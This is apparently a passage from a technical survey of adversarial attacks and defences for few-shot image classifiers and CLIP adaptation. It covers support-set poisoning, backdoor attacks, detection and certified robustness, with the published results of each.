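The learners above were small networks, meta-trained on tens of thousands of images. Developers now often start from a large pretrained model such as CLIP, which learned from about 400 million pairs of images and captions. CLIP turns an image into features $h(x)$ and a phrase such as "a photo of a dog" into features $t_{\text{dog}}$ of the same length. It then compares their directions:

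$$p(y = k \mid x) = \frac{e^{\cos(h(x),\,t_k)/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{\cos(h(x),\,t_j)/\tau}}.$$

The constant $\tau$ is usually 0.01, so small differences in cosine have a large effect on the probabilities. If the cosine is 0.27 for "cat" and 0.25 for "dog", and there are no other classes, the model assigns "cat" a probability of 88%. A perturbation that lowers the cosine for "cat" and raises the cosine for "dog" by 0.02 each gives "dog" a probability of 88% instead.

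CLIP can classify images with no labelled examples, but a few usually improve its accuracy. There are several ways to use them:

- Prompt learning replaces the words around the class name with vectors fitted to the support images. *Learning to Prompt for Vision-Language Models* (2021) found that two images per class were enough, on average, to clearly beat hand-written prompts.
- A linear layer can take the image features as input, much as in R2-D2.
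- Tip-Adapter, which *CLIP Adaptation by Intra-modal Overlap Reduction* (2024) describes, stores the features and labels of the support images. It adds a score for the query's similarity to them to CLIP's usual score, and needs no training.
- LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, adds a small correction to the weight matrices of the network. It replaces a matrix $W_0$ with $W_0 + BA$, where $B$ has only a few columns and $A$ only a few rows. With two of each, a 768-by-768 matrix needs 3,072 new numbers instead of 589,824.

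Ghiasvand, Ehsani Oskouie and colleagues (2025), in *Few-Shot Adversarial Low-Rank Fine-Tuning of Vision-Language Models*, measured how well CLIP resists attack after ordinary LoRA adaptation. They tested it on eight datasets using 20-step PGD with a budget of 2 (apparently in brightness levels), a quarter of what Goldblum and colleagues used. Four of the datasets appear below.

| Dataset | Clean, 1-shot | Robust, 1-shot | Clean, 16-shot | Robust, 16-shot |
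|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 70.24% | 4.73% | 73.41% | 5.51% |
| Caltech101, common objects | 94.20% | 26.26% | 96.31% | 31.05% |
| Oxford Pets, breeds of cat and dog | 92.14% | 17.21% | 92.18% | 7.14% |
| Flowers102, kinds of flower | 82.45% | 3.15% | 98.19% | 13.09% |

Increasing the number of support images per class from one to 16 raised average clean accuracy across all eight datasets from 78.1% to 85.0%, but average robust accuracy rose only from 8.3% to 10.0%. More examples did not reliably help against attack. On Oxford Pets, robust accuracy fell by ten points while clean accuracy stayed the same.

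The experiments also show that testing with a one-step attack can overstate a model's robustness. On ImageNet with 16 images per class, accuracy was 14.56% under FGSM, a one-step attack, with a budget of 10, but only 5.51% under PGD, an iterative attack, with a budget of 2.

These models probably keep some accuracy because the perturbation budget is so small. In *Diversifying Counterattacks* (2025), ten-step PGD at 4/255 reduced unadapted CLIP's accuracy from 85.08% to 0.00% on CIFAR-10 and from 57.16% to 0.00% on CIFAR-100. *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (2026) reports another large pretrained model without a defence that had 86.10% clean accuracy on CIFAR-100 and 0.00% under every attack tested.

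### Inherited from the features or changed by adaptation

Prompt learning, a linear layer and Tip-Adapter all leave CLIP's image features unchanged. They can move the boundaries between classes, but a faint perturbation can still shift an image's features a long way. Each adapted classifier should therefore share CLIP's vulnerability.

Sheng, Liang and colleagues (2025) test this directly in *R-TPT*, although their prompts adapt to each test image without labels instead of to a support set. They made adversarial examples against CLIP before adaptation, as an attacker who knew nothing about the prompts would. Ordinary prompt tuning hardly helped. On Oxford Pets, it raised CLIP's accuracy under attack from 0.0% to 0.1%, while accuracy on clean images was 83.5% before tuning and 84.7% after. On Caltech101, accuracy under attack rose from 2.6% to 7.0%. Sheng and colleagues explain that the attack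 moves an image's features far across the boundary, while prompt tuning shifts the boundary only slightly.

An attacker can also target the features directly, without using the classes. *Attacking Attention of Foundation Models Disrupts Downstream Tasks* (2025) describes perturbations that make a pretrained image encoder attend to irrelevant parts of a picture. They lowered performance on several tasks, even though the attacker did not know what the encoder would be used for. Sheng and colleagues point out that many developers choose from a handful of public CLIP models, so an attacker can often guess which features a service uses.

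The boundary between classes still makes some difference to robustness. *Learning What Not to Learn* (Chen, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) describes ordinary prompt tuning as vulnerable but cites methods that improve robustness by fitting the prompts to attacked images. If an attacker can shift an image's features only part of the way towards another class, a better boundary may still classify the image correctly.

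Stronger evidence that classifiers inherit vulnerability from the networks they are built on comes from tests with larger training sets. Çağatan, Tal and Gürsoy (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision*, compared eight ResNet-50 networks, seven of which had learned their features without labels. They froze each network, trained a linear layer on it for several new datasets and measured the share of accuracy lost under attack. The networks that lost most on ImageNet also tended to lose most on the new datasets, with a rank correlation of 0.93, though eight networks is a small sample.

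When Çağatan and colleagues instead retrained all the weights for each new dataset, the correlation for attacks computed separately for each image fell to 0.12. These attacks also reduced accuracy less, by an average of 49% compared with 60% with a linear layer. For universal perturbations, which use one pattern for every image, the correlation was still 0.88. Retraining the features can change how easily an attacker fools a model on a particular image, but weaknesses common to many images seem to remain.

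Robustness can rise or fall during adaptation. In *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning*, Li, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues (2025) adapted a vision transformer with seven methods, including LoRA, a linear layer and full retraining, and attacked it during the process with PGD at only 1/255. On Caltech-256, a dataset of everyday objects, robust accuracy under several of these methods rose to about 25% after 400 steps and then fell to about 10%, while clean accuracy climbed to about 90%. The early rise is partly expected, because a model that has not yet learned the classes also fails on clean images. The later fall is more informative, because the model became less robust as it became more accurate. Li and colleagues suggest that it was learning fragile features of the new dataset.

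Results for CLIP also conflict. *Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness of Vision Language Models* (2024) reports that fine-tuning on clean images alone made CLIP significantly more robust. But in *Closed-Loop Bidirectional Prompting for Adversarial Robustness of Vision Language Models* (2026), fine-tuning on clean images lowered robust accuracy from 1.15% to 0.93% on ImageNet and raised it from 1.04% to 2.10% on Oxford Pets. Differences in attacks and training data may explain the disagreement.

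LoRA also alters the image features, and Ghiasvand and colleagues likewise found mixed results. As the number of support images per class increased from one to 16, robust accuracy rose by ten points on Flowers102 and fell by ten on Oxford Pets. Ordinary adaptation can make a pretrained model somewhat easier or harder to fool, but on both datasets an attack limited to changes of two brightness levels caused errors on more than four-fifths of the images.

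## Altering the few labelled examples

A support attack alters the labelled examples but not the query images. The earliest such attack on few-shot learners appears to be MetaAttacker, which Xu and colleagues published in 2020.

### A search without the test images

MetaAttacker is a white-box attack that alters a limited number of the 25 support images, changing each pixel value in a photograph by at most eight levels.

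The attacker has no query images, so the loss on the original support images stands in for the loss on future queries. If the adapted classifier can't recognise the clean versions of the very images it learned from, it will probably fail on other pictures of the same classes too. Once the attacker has chosen which images to alter, each step of the attack has four parts:

1. Let the learner adapt to the support set, with the altered images in their current state.
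2. Measure the adapted classifier's loss on the 25 original images.
3. Compute the gradient of this loss with respect to each altered image, working back through the adaptation.
4. Move every pixel value in those images by 0.2 brightness levels in the direction that raises the loss, and cut back any change of more than eight levels.

The attack takes 100 such steps, so a pixel value could move 20 levels in all, more than enough to cross the permitted range.

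The attacker also has to choose which images to alter. There are 53,130 ways to pick five images from 25, and each would need its own run of 100 steps. MetaAttacker chooses greedily instead. It tries each image alone, keeps the one that raises the loss most, then tries each of the other 24 together with it, and continues until it has five. This takes $25 + 24 + 23 + 22 + 21 = 115$ runs. The method can miss the best combination, because two images that do little harm separately may do a lot together.

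### How far MAML's accuracy falls

The table gives MAML's accuracy on unaltered queries in 5-way 5-shot mini-ImageNet tasks, after one, five or ten gradient steps of adaptation.

| Altered support images | One step | Five steps | Ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.3% | 64.8% | 66.5% |
| 1 of 25 | 48.2% | 55.6% | 56.6% |
| 2 of 25 | 42.6% | 44.6% | 51.2% |
| 5 of 25 | 25.6% | 33.0% | 40.6% |
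| 10 of 25 | 16.2% | 20.4% | 22.8% |
| 10 of 25, random noise | 62.2% | 64.1% | 65.4% |

With one adaptation step, a single altered image causes about 15 extra errors per hundred later queries. Random noise within the same size limit causes about one extra error per hundred, even when added to ten images, so the direction of the change matters as much here as it does for fixed classifiers.

With ten altered images, the attacked MAML models did no better than a network adapted to clean images from random starting parameters, so the attack cancelled the whole benefit of meta-training. The 16.2% accuracy is below chance, which means that the model had learned something false about the classes.

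The clean accuracies somewhat overstate MAML's overall performance because Xu and colleagues kept only tasks on which it scored over 55%, reasoning that attacking a failed classifier is pointless. Across all tasks, its clean accuracy was 58.8% after one step and 63.1% after ten. The experiment doesn't measure how many errors an attack adds on harder tasks.

They also conclude that more adaptation steps make MAML more robust. This is a little surprising, since the altered images influence the weights again at each extra step. The clean images do too, which may explain the result. Alternatively, the attack may have become less effective because the attacker has to follow the gradient back through ten steps instead of one. On the handwritten characters of Omniglot, the advantage almost disappears. With ten altered images and a budget of 0.3, accuracy was 61.4% after one step and 62.4% after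 ten, compared with over 99% on clean support sets.

For comparison, Xu and colleagues cite an earlier attack on Inception, a classifier trained on a large dataset. By altering one training image, the attackers changed Inception's answer for one chosen test image 57% of the time. MetaAttacker, by contrast, lowers accuracy on test images in general.

### Harming one class through another

An attacker can also use MetaAttacker against a single class. If the attacker alters all five cat images, each by no more than eight levels, MAML correctly classifies only about 10% of new cats. The attacker can also make MAML misclassify some new cats by altering only the dog images, which Xu and colleagues call an influence attack. This works best when MAML takes one step. With more steps, altering the cat images is a stronger attack.

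Whether an influence attack works depends on how the learner combines its examples. On Omniglot, SNAIL was easy to fool through either class, while prototypical networks were very vulnerable to changes in the target class and almost immune to changes in another one. (They report similar results for mini-ImageNet.)

The geometry of class averages accounts for much of the difference. In a prototypical network, altering the dog images moves only the dog average. The boundary stays halfway between the two averages, so the cat average is always on its own side. If cat queries are spread symmetrically around the cat average, at least half of them stay on that side too, wherever the dog average goes. An attacker who alters the cat images doesn't face this limit and can move the cat average away from all the cats. SNAIL and MAML don't have this limit either, because they combine the examples of all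 the classes.

### Images optimised as a group

Oldewage and colleagues built a stronger attack, which they call adversarial support poisoning. It alters many support images jointly by running PGD through the adaptation, so that the changes can reinforce each other. It uses the loss on a set of labelled query images that the attacker has collected, called the seed set, instead of the support loss. The researchers then measured accuracy on up to 50 other query sets from the same task.

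They compared it with the swap attack, which takes much less computation. The attacker lets the learner adapt to clean images, makes ordinary adversarial queries against the adapted model, and then puts those queries into the support set with their correct labels. Suppose a perturbation gives a cat picture features typical of dogs. As a query, the picture produces one wrong answer, but as a support image labelled "cat", it shifts the learner's representation of cats towards dogs. The swap attack doesn't take account of how the learner will use the support image, though, so one would expect it to be weaker.

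The learner was Simple CNAPs, which combines the adjustable feature extractor of CNAPs with the class averages of prototypical networks. The tasks came from Meta-Dataset, a collection of image datasets with varying numbers of classes and examples, where a support set can contain up to 500 images. The attacker altered 20% of the examples in every class, each by up to 5% of the brightness range, or about 13 levels. The table shows accuracy on new queries for six of the ten datasets.

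| Dataset | Clean | Joint attack | Swap attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 52.2% | 14.8% | 42.8% |
| Aircraft | 78.5% | 7.2% | 65.3% |
| Birds | 71.4% | 8.9% | 50.6% |
| Flowers | 89.1% | 27.7% | 78.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | 53.5% | 7.7% | 25.0% |
| MNIST | 90.3% | 68.9% | 85.8% |

The joint attack did more damage on all ten datasets, usually by a wide margin. MNIST was the most resistant, as simple black-and-white images tend to be.

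The attack's perturbations partly overfit the seed queries used to make them, but most of the drop in accuracy carries over to new queries. On ImageNet, accuracy was 1.5% on the seed queries and 14.8% on new ones. On CIFAR-10, it was 1.6% and 13.5%.

### A slightly different feature extractor

In these tests the attacker had the exact model that would learn from the altered images. Oldewage and colleagues next made the images on one Simple CNAPs model, the surrogate, and gave them to others. The surrogate's feature extractor was a ResNet18 with task-specific adjustments. One target used the same network with the adjustments turned off. Another used a second ResNet18, also without adjustments, trained on the same data under similar conditions. These differences between models are about as small as one could make, and fixed classifiers with larger differences often share adversarial examples.

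The tests used CIFAR-100, with half the support images altered by up to 30% of the brightness range, or about 76 levels. The paper describes such changes as mostly imperceptible, which is hard to accept for photographs.

| Model that learns from the images | Clean | Joint attack | Swap attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| The surrogate itself | 54.5% | 3.6% | 6.6% |
| Same extractor, no adjustments | 50.5% | 32.7% | 28.2% |
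| Second extractor | 40.1% | 28.9% | 29.9% |

Most of the damage disappeared when the attacks were transferred to the second extractor, and so did the advantage of optimising the images together. Both attacks still transferred well when the attacker altered the entire support set, reducing the second extractor's accuracy to 10.2% and 9.0%. An attacker with that much control would have simpler options, such as supplying the wrong pictures.

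In another test, on ImageNet photographs with a budget of 10%, the joint attack transferred worse than the swap attack. It cut the surrogate's accuracy from 54.1% to 16.0%, while the swap attack lowered it only to 50.9%. But on the second extractor, the joint attack lowered accuracy from 45.7% to 41.8%, and the swap attack lowered it to 35.7%.

The swap attack, oddly, did more harm to a model it was not made for, and the paper doesn't explain why. The joint attack's failure is easier to understand, because a jointly optimised set can exploit anything in the surrogate's adaptation, including accidental details of how its features are arranged, whereas perturbations that fool an ordinary classifier often exploit features that other networks also use.

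Oldewage and colleagues tried four remedies. Two address the possibility that the attack had overfitted to the surrogate or to the clean images around the altered ones:

- They randomly switched off or blurred the surrogate's task-specific adjustments during the attack (a form of dropout). Transfer improved slightly, but the difference between the two attacks remained statistically insignificant.
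- They kept replacing the clean support images while optimising the altered ones. Simple CNAPs reads the support set as a whole, so an altered image may work only in the company it was made for. With half the set altered, the second extractor still had 30.0% accuracy under the joint attack and 31.0% under the swap attack. With 20% altered, the figures were 51.7% and 48.4%, from a clean accuracy of 55.1%.

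They also tried a "hot start", which spends the first half of the steps on an ordinary query attack and the second half on the joint attack, so that the joint attack begins near the perturbations that had transferred better. In the ImageNet test with the 10% budget, the second extractor still had 43.1% accuracy, so the hot start did less harm than the plain joint attack.

Only relabelling made a clear difference. Because the surrogate and the target may draw their class boundaries in different places, the researchers gave the surrogate the target's labels for the support images instead of the true ones. The joint attack then lowered the second extractor's accuracy from 43.9% to 19.2%, and the swap attack lowered it to 21.4%. Relabelling helped both attacks about equally, but it requires the target's predictions, which an attacker may not have before the target has adapted.

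Oldewage and colleagues conclude that poor transfer rules out the joint attack in practice, since attackers rarely know the inner workings of their target. This seems right for a company that keeps its few-shot learner private, though the evidence comes mainly from one kind of learner and two small feature extractors. Their conclusion is less reassuring for anyone who builds on a public model. If a user adds a standard final layer to a well-known feature extractor, an attacker can download the same extractor and come close to the white-box case.

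### Attacks on users of public models

Wang, Zou and Jia (2024), in *FCert*, consider such a user, who uses CLIP or Meta's image model DINOv2 as a fixed feature extractor and collects a few images per class from the internet. They acknowledge that an attacker may be unable to tamper with the support set if it is small and comes from a trusted source. A user who personally takes 25 photographs, for example, faces little risk from a support attack.

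For users who do rely on outside images, they describe the feature-collision attack, an existing method that targets one chosen test image $x_{\text{test}}$. The attacker takes a support image $x$ from the class that the test image should end up in, and looks for

$$\min_{\delta}\ \|h(x+\delta) - h(x_{\text{test}})\|_2 + \lambda\,\|\delta\|_2,$$

where $h$ is the public feature extractor. The first term makes the two images look the same to the extractor, and the second keeps the change small. Suppose the test image is a dog and the support image a cat. The altered cat still looks like a cat to people and carries the right label, but its features are those of the dog. A classifier that learns to call these features "cat" will say the same of the dog.

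The attack doesn't need a gradient through the adaptation, so the attacker doesn't have to know which final layer the user will fit. But the attacker must have the test image in advance. Wang and colleagues also set $\lambda$ to zero in their experiments, which removes the penalty on visible changes, so we can learn little from those results about faint perturbations.

Support images can also carry a backdoor, a hidden rule that makes a classifier give the attacker's chosen class whenever the query contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. *Does Few-shot Learning Suffer from Backdoor Attacks?* (2024) describes a version that needs no visible trigger in the support set. The attacker adds one faint perturbation to images of the chosen class, which draws their features towards those of images with the trigger, and another to images of all the other classes, which pushes their features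 away. The attacker alters every support image, since the changes are so hard to see, and the user then fine-tunes the model on this set. The attack is meant to preserve accuracy on queries without the trigger, so that a user who tests the classifier on ordinary images finds nothing wrong.

An attacker who uploads images to a public collection can't know which other classes a user will choose. *Towards A Conceptually Simple Defensive Approach for Few-shot classifiers* tests whether an attack can work without this knowledge. The attack alters all five images of one class and draws new images of other, randomly chosen classes at every step, so the perturbations can't depend on a particular choice of classes. When the researchers placed the five altered images in new tasks, most queries from the attacked class still got the wrong label, so an altered set can be reused. Adding the same perturbations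 to five different images of the class worked less well.

### Detecting an altered set

Altered support images of a class can resemble each other more than real photographs do, so a check for images that don't fit together can miss them. The same paper tested this by leaving out one of a class's five support images and classifying it using the other four. For a prototypical network on mini-ImageNet, accuracy was 67.9% when all five were clean and 99.9% when PGD had altered all five with a budget of 12/255. The attack had moved the whole group to the same wrong region of the network's feature space.

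The detector makes use of this. It was first set out in *Detection of Adversarial Supports in Few-shot Classifiers Using Self-Similarity and Filtering* (2020), and it works in three stages:

1. Leave out one of the five images and compute the learner's class scores for it, with the other four as its support images.
2. Pass the four through a filter that removes fine detail, and compute the scores again.
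3. Add up the absolute differences between the two sets of scores, and flag the class if the total exceeds a threshold.

Filtering clean photographs changes little. If all five images carry a perturbation, the filter removes it from four of them and leaves it in the fifth, which then no longer matches the others.

The best filter was an autoencoder, a network trained to reproduce an image while preserving the features the few-shot learner extracts from it. The researchers measured detection by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen altered set scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. For PGD at 12/255 on mini-ImageNet, the autoencoder reached 0.999 with each of three learners. A simple median filter, which replaces each pixel with the median of its neighbourhood, reached 0.995 to 0.998. Cruder filters were inconsistent. Random noise, for example,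 gave 0.998 with a prototypical network but 0.657 with a Cross-Attention Network, which compares query and support images region by region.

The detector also depends on comparing scores instead of final labels. A version that only checked whether the left-out image got the right label had an AUROC of 0.451 with a Relation Network, even with the autoencoder.

Detection was less reliable when the attacker altered one image instead of five. The altered image has a one-in-five chance of being the one left out, in which case the filter works on four clean images and changes nothing important. Averaging over all five choices of which image to leave out should help. A single altered image also did less damage to the classifier.

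The more serious gap is that none of these attacks tried to evade the detector. Many defences of fixed classifiers looked just as good until someone designed an attack specifically for them. The autoencoder is differentiable, so an attacker who knows about it could add the detection score to the loss and search for images that both harm the learner and pass the filter. The AUROC of 0.999 was measured on attacks that ignored the detector, so it does not show how often such an attack would succeed.

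### Discarding the extremes

Wang and colleagues propose FCert, a defence that limits how much a few altered support images can affect the classification, without trying to detect them. For each class, it measures the distance from the query's features to those of each support image in that class, discards the largest and smallest distances, and averages the rest. It then assigns the query to the class with the smallest average. With five images per class, FCert can discard the two largest and two smallest distances, leaving only the middle one.

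Suppose a cat query lies at distances 3, 4, 4, 5 and 6 from the five cat images and 9, 10, 10, 11 and 12 from the five dog images. The middle values are 4 and 10. An attacker who can replace two cat images with ones as distant as they like does best to replace two of the closest. This leaves 4, 5, 6 and two enormous values, so the middle value rises to 6. Replacing the two most distant dog images with copies of the query gives 0, 0, 9, 10 and 10, with 9 in the middle. Since 6 is less than 9, replacing two images in each class cannot change the answer. If the classifier compared averages instead, replacing one cat image with a distant enough one could change it.

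This is a certificate, like randomised smoothing for fixed classifiers, and it covers any replacement of the images, visible or not, including wrong labels. It holds only while the attacker controls fewer than half of a class's images. Wang and colleagues proved that if an attacker may alter one more image than FCert certifies, some choice of changes produces a wrong answer or a tie. FCert's clean accuracy was similar to that of prototypical networks and linear layers, and its guaranteed accuracy was higher than their accuracy under the feature-collision attack.

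With CLIP, the class names offer a further safeguard, because an attacker who tampers with images can't change them. *Provably Robust Adaptation for Language-Empowered Foundation Models* presents LeFCert, a method that adds to each class's score the distance between the query and a phrase such as "a photo of a dog". The weight of this text term depends on how far the support images lie from the phrase, so LeFCert also discards extreme distances when setting the weight. The table gives results for tieredImageNet, a larger subset of ImageNet, in tasks with five classes and ten images per class. Certified accuracy is the share of queries that the method classifies correctly and that provably keep their label.

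| Method | Clean | 1 altered | 3 altered | 5 altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCert | 92% | 88% | 70% | 0% |
| LeFCert | 98% | 96% | 92% | 0% |

The number altered is the total across all 50 support images. The guarantee breaks down at five because the attacker could alter five images in the same class, which is half of that class. The test used only 50 queries, so each counts for two percentage points, but the gap at three altered images is too large to be chance.

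These certificates assume the worst case separately for each query, as if the attacker could choose a new set of altered images every time. In reality, the attacker has to use one altered set for all queries. When the researchers accounted for this in a test with 500 queries on tieredImageNet, certified accuracy with four altered images rose from 71% to 85%.

Another variant can certify some answers even when most of a class's images have been altered, provided each change is small. It adds noise to the images, removes it with a diffusion model and averages the features over 1,000 noisy copies. With seven altered images, it certified 48% of queries. But the guarantee covers only perturbations with an L2 norm of 0.1. Spread evenly over a 224-by-224 colour image with values from 0 to 1, that is about a fifteenth of a brightness level per value, far less than any of the attacks above use. It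 also took about an hour to run ten tasks, compared with five and a half seconds for the basic method.

Trimming does not protect against query attacks, because altering the query changes its distance to every support image. It also needs at least three images per class. With three, it can discard the smallest and largest distances and withstand one altered image. With fewer, it cannot discard any distances and gives no protection.

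## Ordinary examples that mislead a few-shot learner

A few-shot learner can fail even when every support image is a real, correctly labeled photograph. Agarwal and colleagues showed this by varying only which unaltered images the learner adapted to. With one image per class, the choice could change the same learner's accuracy on a task from about 5% to almost 90%.

### A search through real photographs

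For every task, the researchers kept 200 of each class's 600 labelled images as queries and searched the other 400 for support images. A 5-way 1-shot task then has $400^5$ possible support sets, about ten trillion, so they searched greedily:

1. Pick one random support image for each class.
2. Try each of the 400 candidates for the first class while the other four support images stay the same. Let the learner adapt each time, and measure its accuracy on the 1,000 queries.
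3. Keep the candidate that gives the lowest accuracy, and do the same for the next class.
4. After the last class, start again with the first. The researchers made three passes in all.

One pass of the search adapts the model 2,000 times, which took about three minutes on one graphics processor. The same search finds good support sets if it instead keeps the candidate that gives the highest accuracy.

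In one CIFAR-FS task, MetaOptNet with its support vector machine had to distinguish snails, red peppers, beds, plains (the landscape) and telephones. Its accuracy was 73.5% with the initial images. Replacing the snail image with the worst one lowered accuracy to 53.8%, and doing the same for the red pepper lowered it to 37%. After the search had also replaced the bed, plain and telephone images, accuracy was 2.9%.

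The table gives averages over many tasks for this learner and for a prototypical network on a different dataset. The "random" column gives results for the usual test, which draws support images at random.

| Learner and dataset | Images per class | Worst | Random | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaOptNet, CIFAR-FS | 1 | 5.27% | 70.79% | 87.65% |
| | 5 | 14.92% | 83.98% | 93.36% |
| | 10 | 22.24% | 87.11% | 93.56% |
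| Prototypical network, mini-ImageNet | 1 | 4.69% | 53.42% | 76.46% |
| | 5 | 9.53% | 70.60% | 85.33% |
| | 10 | 15.39% | 75.91% | 87.31% |

MetaOptNet did as well with the best single image per class as with ten random ones. With the worst images, both learners scored far below the 20% expected from guessing. Four other learners, including MAML and R2D2, had similar ranges of accuracy, and adapting the whole network rather than only its final layer made no clear difference. Because the search is greedy, even worse support sets may exist.

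### Misleading images that look normal

Agarwal and colleagues inspected examples of the worst support images and found correct labels and mostly typical pictures, so mislabelled or bizarre images probably don't explain these results. The few odd ones included a mobile phone labelled "telephone" and a greyscale image of a plain. The ten-image results also make a handful of bad pictures an unlikely cause, because the search had to find ten different misleading images for every class.

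Of the 3,991 different support sets that the search tried on one CIFAR-FS task, 3,335 gave an accuracy below 50%. Bad sets are therefore numerous, but this doesn't mean that 84% of all sets are bad, because the search mostly tried sets similar to bad ones. Once it had chosen misleading images for two classes, no candidate image for the third could bring accuracy back above 50%. The harm therefore comes from combinations of images, and an image that ruins one support set may be harmless in another.

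### Why separate classes are not enough

In one test task, a linear classifier trained on the features of all 400 candidates per class reached 94.3% accuracy. The few-shot learner reached 2.9% on the same features when given the worst single image per class. The network's features separated the classes well, but a few examples were not enough to determine the boundary.

For example, suppose a network gives each image two features. The first is always −1 for class A and 1 for class B, so it separates the classes perfectly. The second is spread evenly from −10 to 10 in both classes. With one example per class, the boundary with the widest margin runs halfway between the two examples, at right angles to the line that joins them.

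If the examples are (−1, 0) and (1, 0), the boundary is vertical and the classifier makes no mistakes. If they are (−1, 8) and (1, −8), the boundary is almost horizontal, so the classifier relies on the irrelevant second feature and gets about half of the images wrong. If most A images had a negative second feature and most B images a positive one, the classifier built from the second pair would do worse than chance on both classes.

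The problem would disappear if the classes were far enough apart. Suppose every image lies within a distance $R$ of its class's centre. If the centres are more than $2R$ apart, a straight boundary can separate the classes, but finding it may take many examples. If they are more than $4R$ apart, any one example per class is enough to classify every query correctly. Two images of the same class are then at most $2R$ apart, while images of different classes are more than $4R - 2R = 2R$ apart, so every query is closer to the example of its own class. In the two-feature case $R$ is about 10, so the centres would have to be over 40 apart, but they are only 2 apart.

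Agarwal and colleagues make a similar argument for Gaussian features. Their model has two classes with centres at $\mu$ and $-\mu$ and independent noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ in each of $d$ features. They prove that if

$$\|\mu\| = \big(d + \sqrt{2dt} + 2t\big)\,\sigma$$

for some $t > 0$, then a boundary fitted to one random example of each class has a tiny error rate, with probability at least $(1-e^{-t})^2$. MetaOptNet uses 2,560 features, so the centres would have to be more than 5,000σ apart. A classifier with unlimited data needs only 6σ to get its error rate down to 0.13%.

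The theorem shows only that this separation is sufficient, so it can't prove that less separated classes are fragile. The required separation also seems larger than necessary for the proof. A typical point lies about $\sigma\sqrt{d}$ from its centre, but the proof appears to use $d$ where $\sqrt{d}$ would be enough. With $R \approx 51\sigma$, the $4R$ rule gives a separation of a little over $200\sigma$, which is still large.

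The same model shows why a single example provides so little information. If the centres are 6σ apart and there are 2,560 features, a classifier that compares each query with one random example per class is right, on average, only about 58% of the time. Chance differences in thousands of irrelevant features outweigh the one real difference. Actual features must be much better organised, since MetaOptNet averages 70.79% accuracy on five classes. But the worst support sets show that they still vary a lot within each class.

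Adding randomly chosen examples helps because their chance differences partly cancel. Adding examples helps less when the search picks all of them, because the search can choose ten images that are unusual in the same way.

### Training on the worst support sets

Agarwal and colleagues tried to fix the problem with a version of adversarial training. They further trained learners that had already gone through ordinary meta-training, using the greedy search to find the worst images for each training task. The table gives worst-case accuracy on 1-shot CIFAR-FS tasks, for classes used in meta-training and for new ones.

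| Learner | Training classes, ordinary | Training classes, adversarial | New classes, ordinary | New classes, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaOptNet, support vector machine | 9.74% | 93.47% | 5.27% | 4.97% |
| MetaOptNet, ridge regression | 77.75% | 90.08% | 5.17% | 5.38% |
| R2D2 | 13.83% | 46.34% | 6.14% | 6.76% |

For the support vector machine, the search could hardly find a harmful support set among the training classes after adversarial training, but it succeeded on new classes as easily as before. Plots of the features suggest this is because the training had pulled the images of each training class into a tight cluster far from the others, as the margin argument requires, while the images of new classes were still spread out.

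The ridge-regression version of MetaOptNet supports this reading. After ordinary meta-training, its worst-case accuracy on the training classes was already 77.75%, but this gave it no protection on new classes. A network can learn to ignore the differences between pictures within each of 64 training classes without learning which differences to ignore in a new class.

It is not quite clear what the experiment tested, though. Agarwal and colleagues write in the main text that the worst-case images replaced the random support images during training, but in the appendix they write that the images were used as queries. If the appendix is right, the learners never had to adapt to a bad support set in training, and training them to do that might work better.

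*Is Support Set Diversity Necessary for Meta-Learning?* reported that keeping the support sets fixed during meta-training did no harm and almost always improved performance. Agarwal and colleagues think this conflicts with their own results, in which the choice of images greatly changed worst-case accuracy on the training classes. But a few-shot learner is meant to handle new classes, and on those they too found that the choice of training images made almost no difference.

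### How often a random choice goes wrong

The search measures the range of possible outcomes, but not how likely a bad one is. It tries thousands of support sets and keeps the worst, which requires correct labels for all the candidates and all 1,000 queries. Someone with that many labels would not need a few-shot learner. The search also reports accuracy on the same queries it used to choose the images. This exaggerates the damage, though probably by no more than a few percentage points with 1,000 queries.

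Random draws give a better idea of how often failure occurs. Fu, Cao and Wu (2022), in *Worst Case Matters for Few-Shot Recognition*, drew 500 random tasks and reported the worst results as well as the average, arguing that a user usually has only one support set and gets no benefit from a good average. For a prototypical network on mini-ImageNet, they found:

| Images per class | Average | Worst 100 of 500 | Worst 10 | Worst |
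|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54.16% | 37.62% | 26.08% | 19.76% |
| 5 | 73.68% | 59.46% | 49.78% | 43.74% |

With one image per class, accuracy on the worst of 500 random tasks was about the level of guessing. The greedy search lowered accuracy to 4.69% for the same method and dataset, almost five standard deviations below the average of the random tasks. A drop that large must be very rare among random tasks. Moderate failure is common, however, since the worst fifth of the random tasks averaged 17 points below the overall mean.

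Even these figures overstate the effect of the support images, because the classes also changed from task to task, and some classes are harder to tell apart than others. In addition, each accuracy came from only 75 queries, which alone would produce a standard deviation of about 6 points, compared with the 10 that Fu and colleagues measured.

A method with a better average can do just as badly in the worst case. One method averaged 68.57% on 1-shot tasks and another 64.93%, but their worst results were almost the same, at 37.33% and 37.58%.

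### How this differs from a faint perturbation

Replacing one photograph of a snail with another is a large change under any norm. It can alter most of the pixels by dozens of levels, so a learner that resists every change of up to 8/255 may still depend heavily on which photograph it is given. The two weaknesses also need different checks, because a filter that removes fine patterns can expose altered support images, but an unaltered photograph has no added pattern to remove.

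Natural images can reduce accuracy as much as altered ones. With five images per class on mini-ImageNet, the worst natural support sets reduced MAML's accuracy to 10.15%, which is lower than Xu and colleagues' pixel attack achieved with ten altered images. The comparison favours the search for natural sets, however, because it chose all 25 images and used the query labels.

An attacker who supplies the support images could use the same method to choose misleading ones, leaving no trace of tampering. The attacker would not need gradients, only a large stock of labelled pictures and a way to test many support sets on the learner or a good copy of it. Agarwal and colleagues did not test whether a support set chosen to mislead one learner also misleads another.

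### Choosing better examples

A well-chosen support set can also help the learner. The best sets that Agarwal and colleagues found raised MetaOptNet's 1-shot accuracy by about 17 points over randomly chosen ones. However, *Exploring Active Learning in Meta-Learning* (Bae, Wang and Sutherland, 2023) points out that Agarwal and colleagues' search is useless in practice because it needs all the labels.

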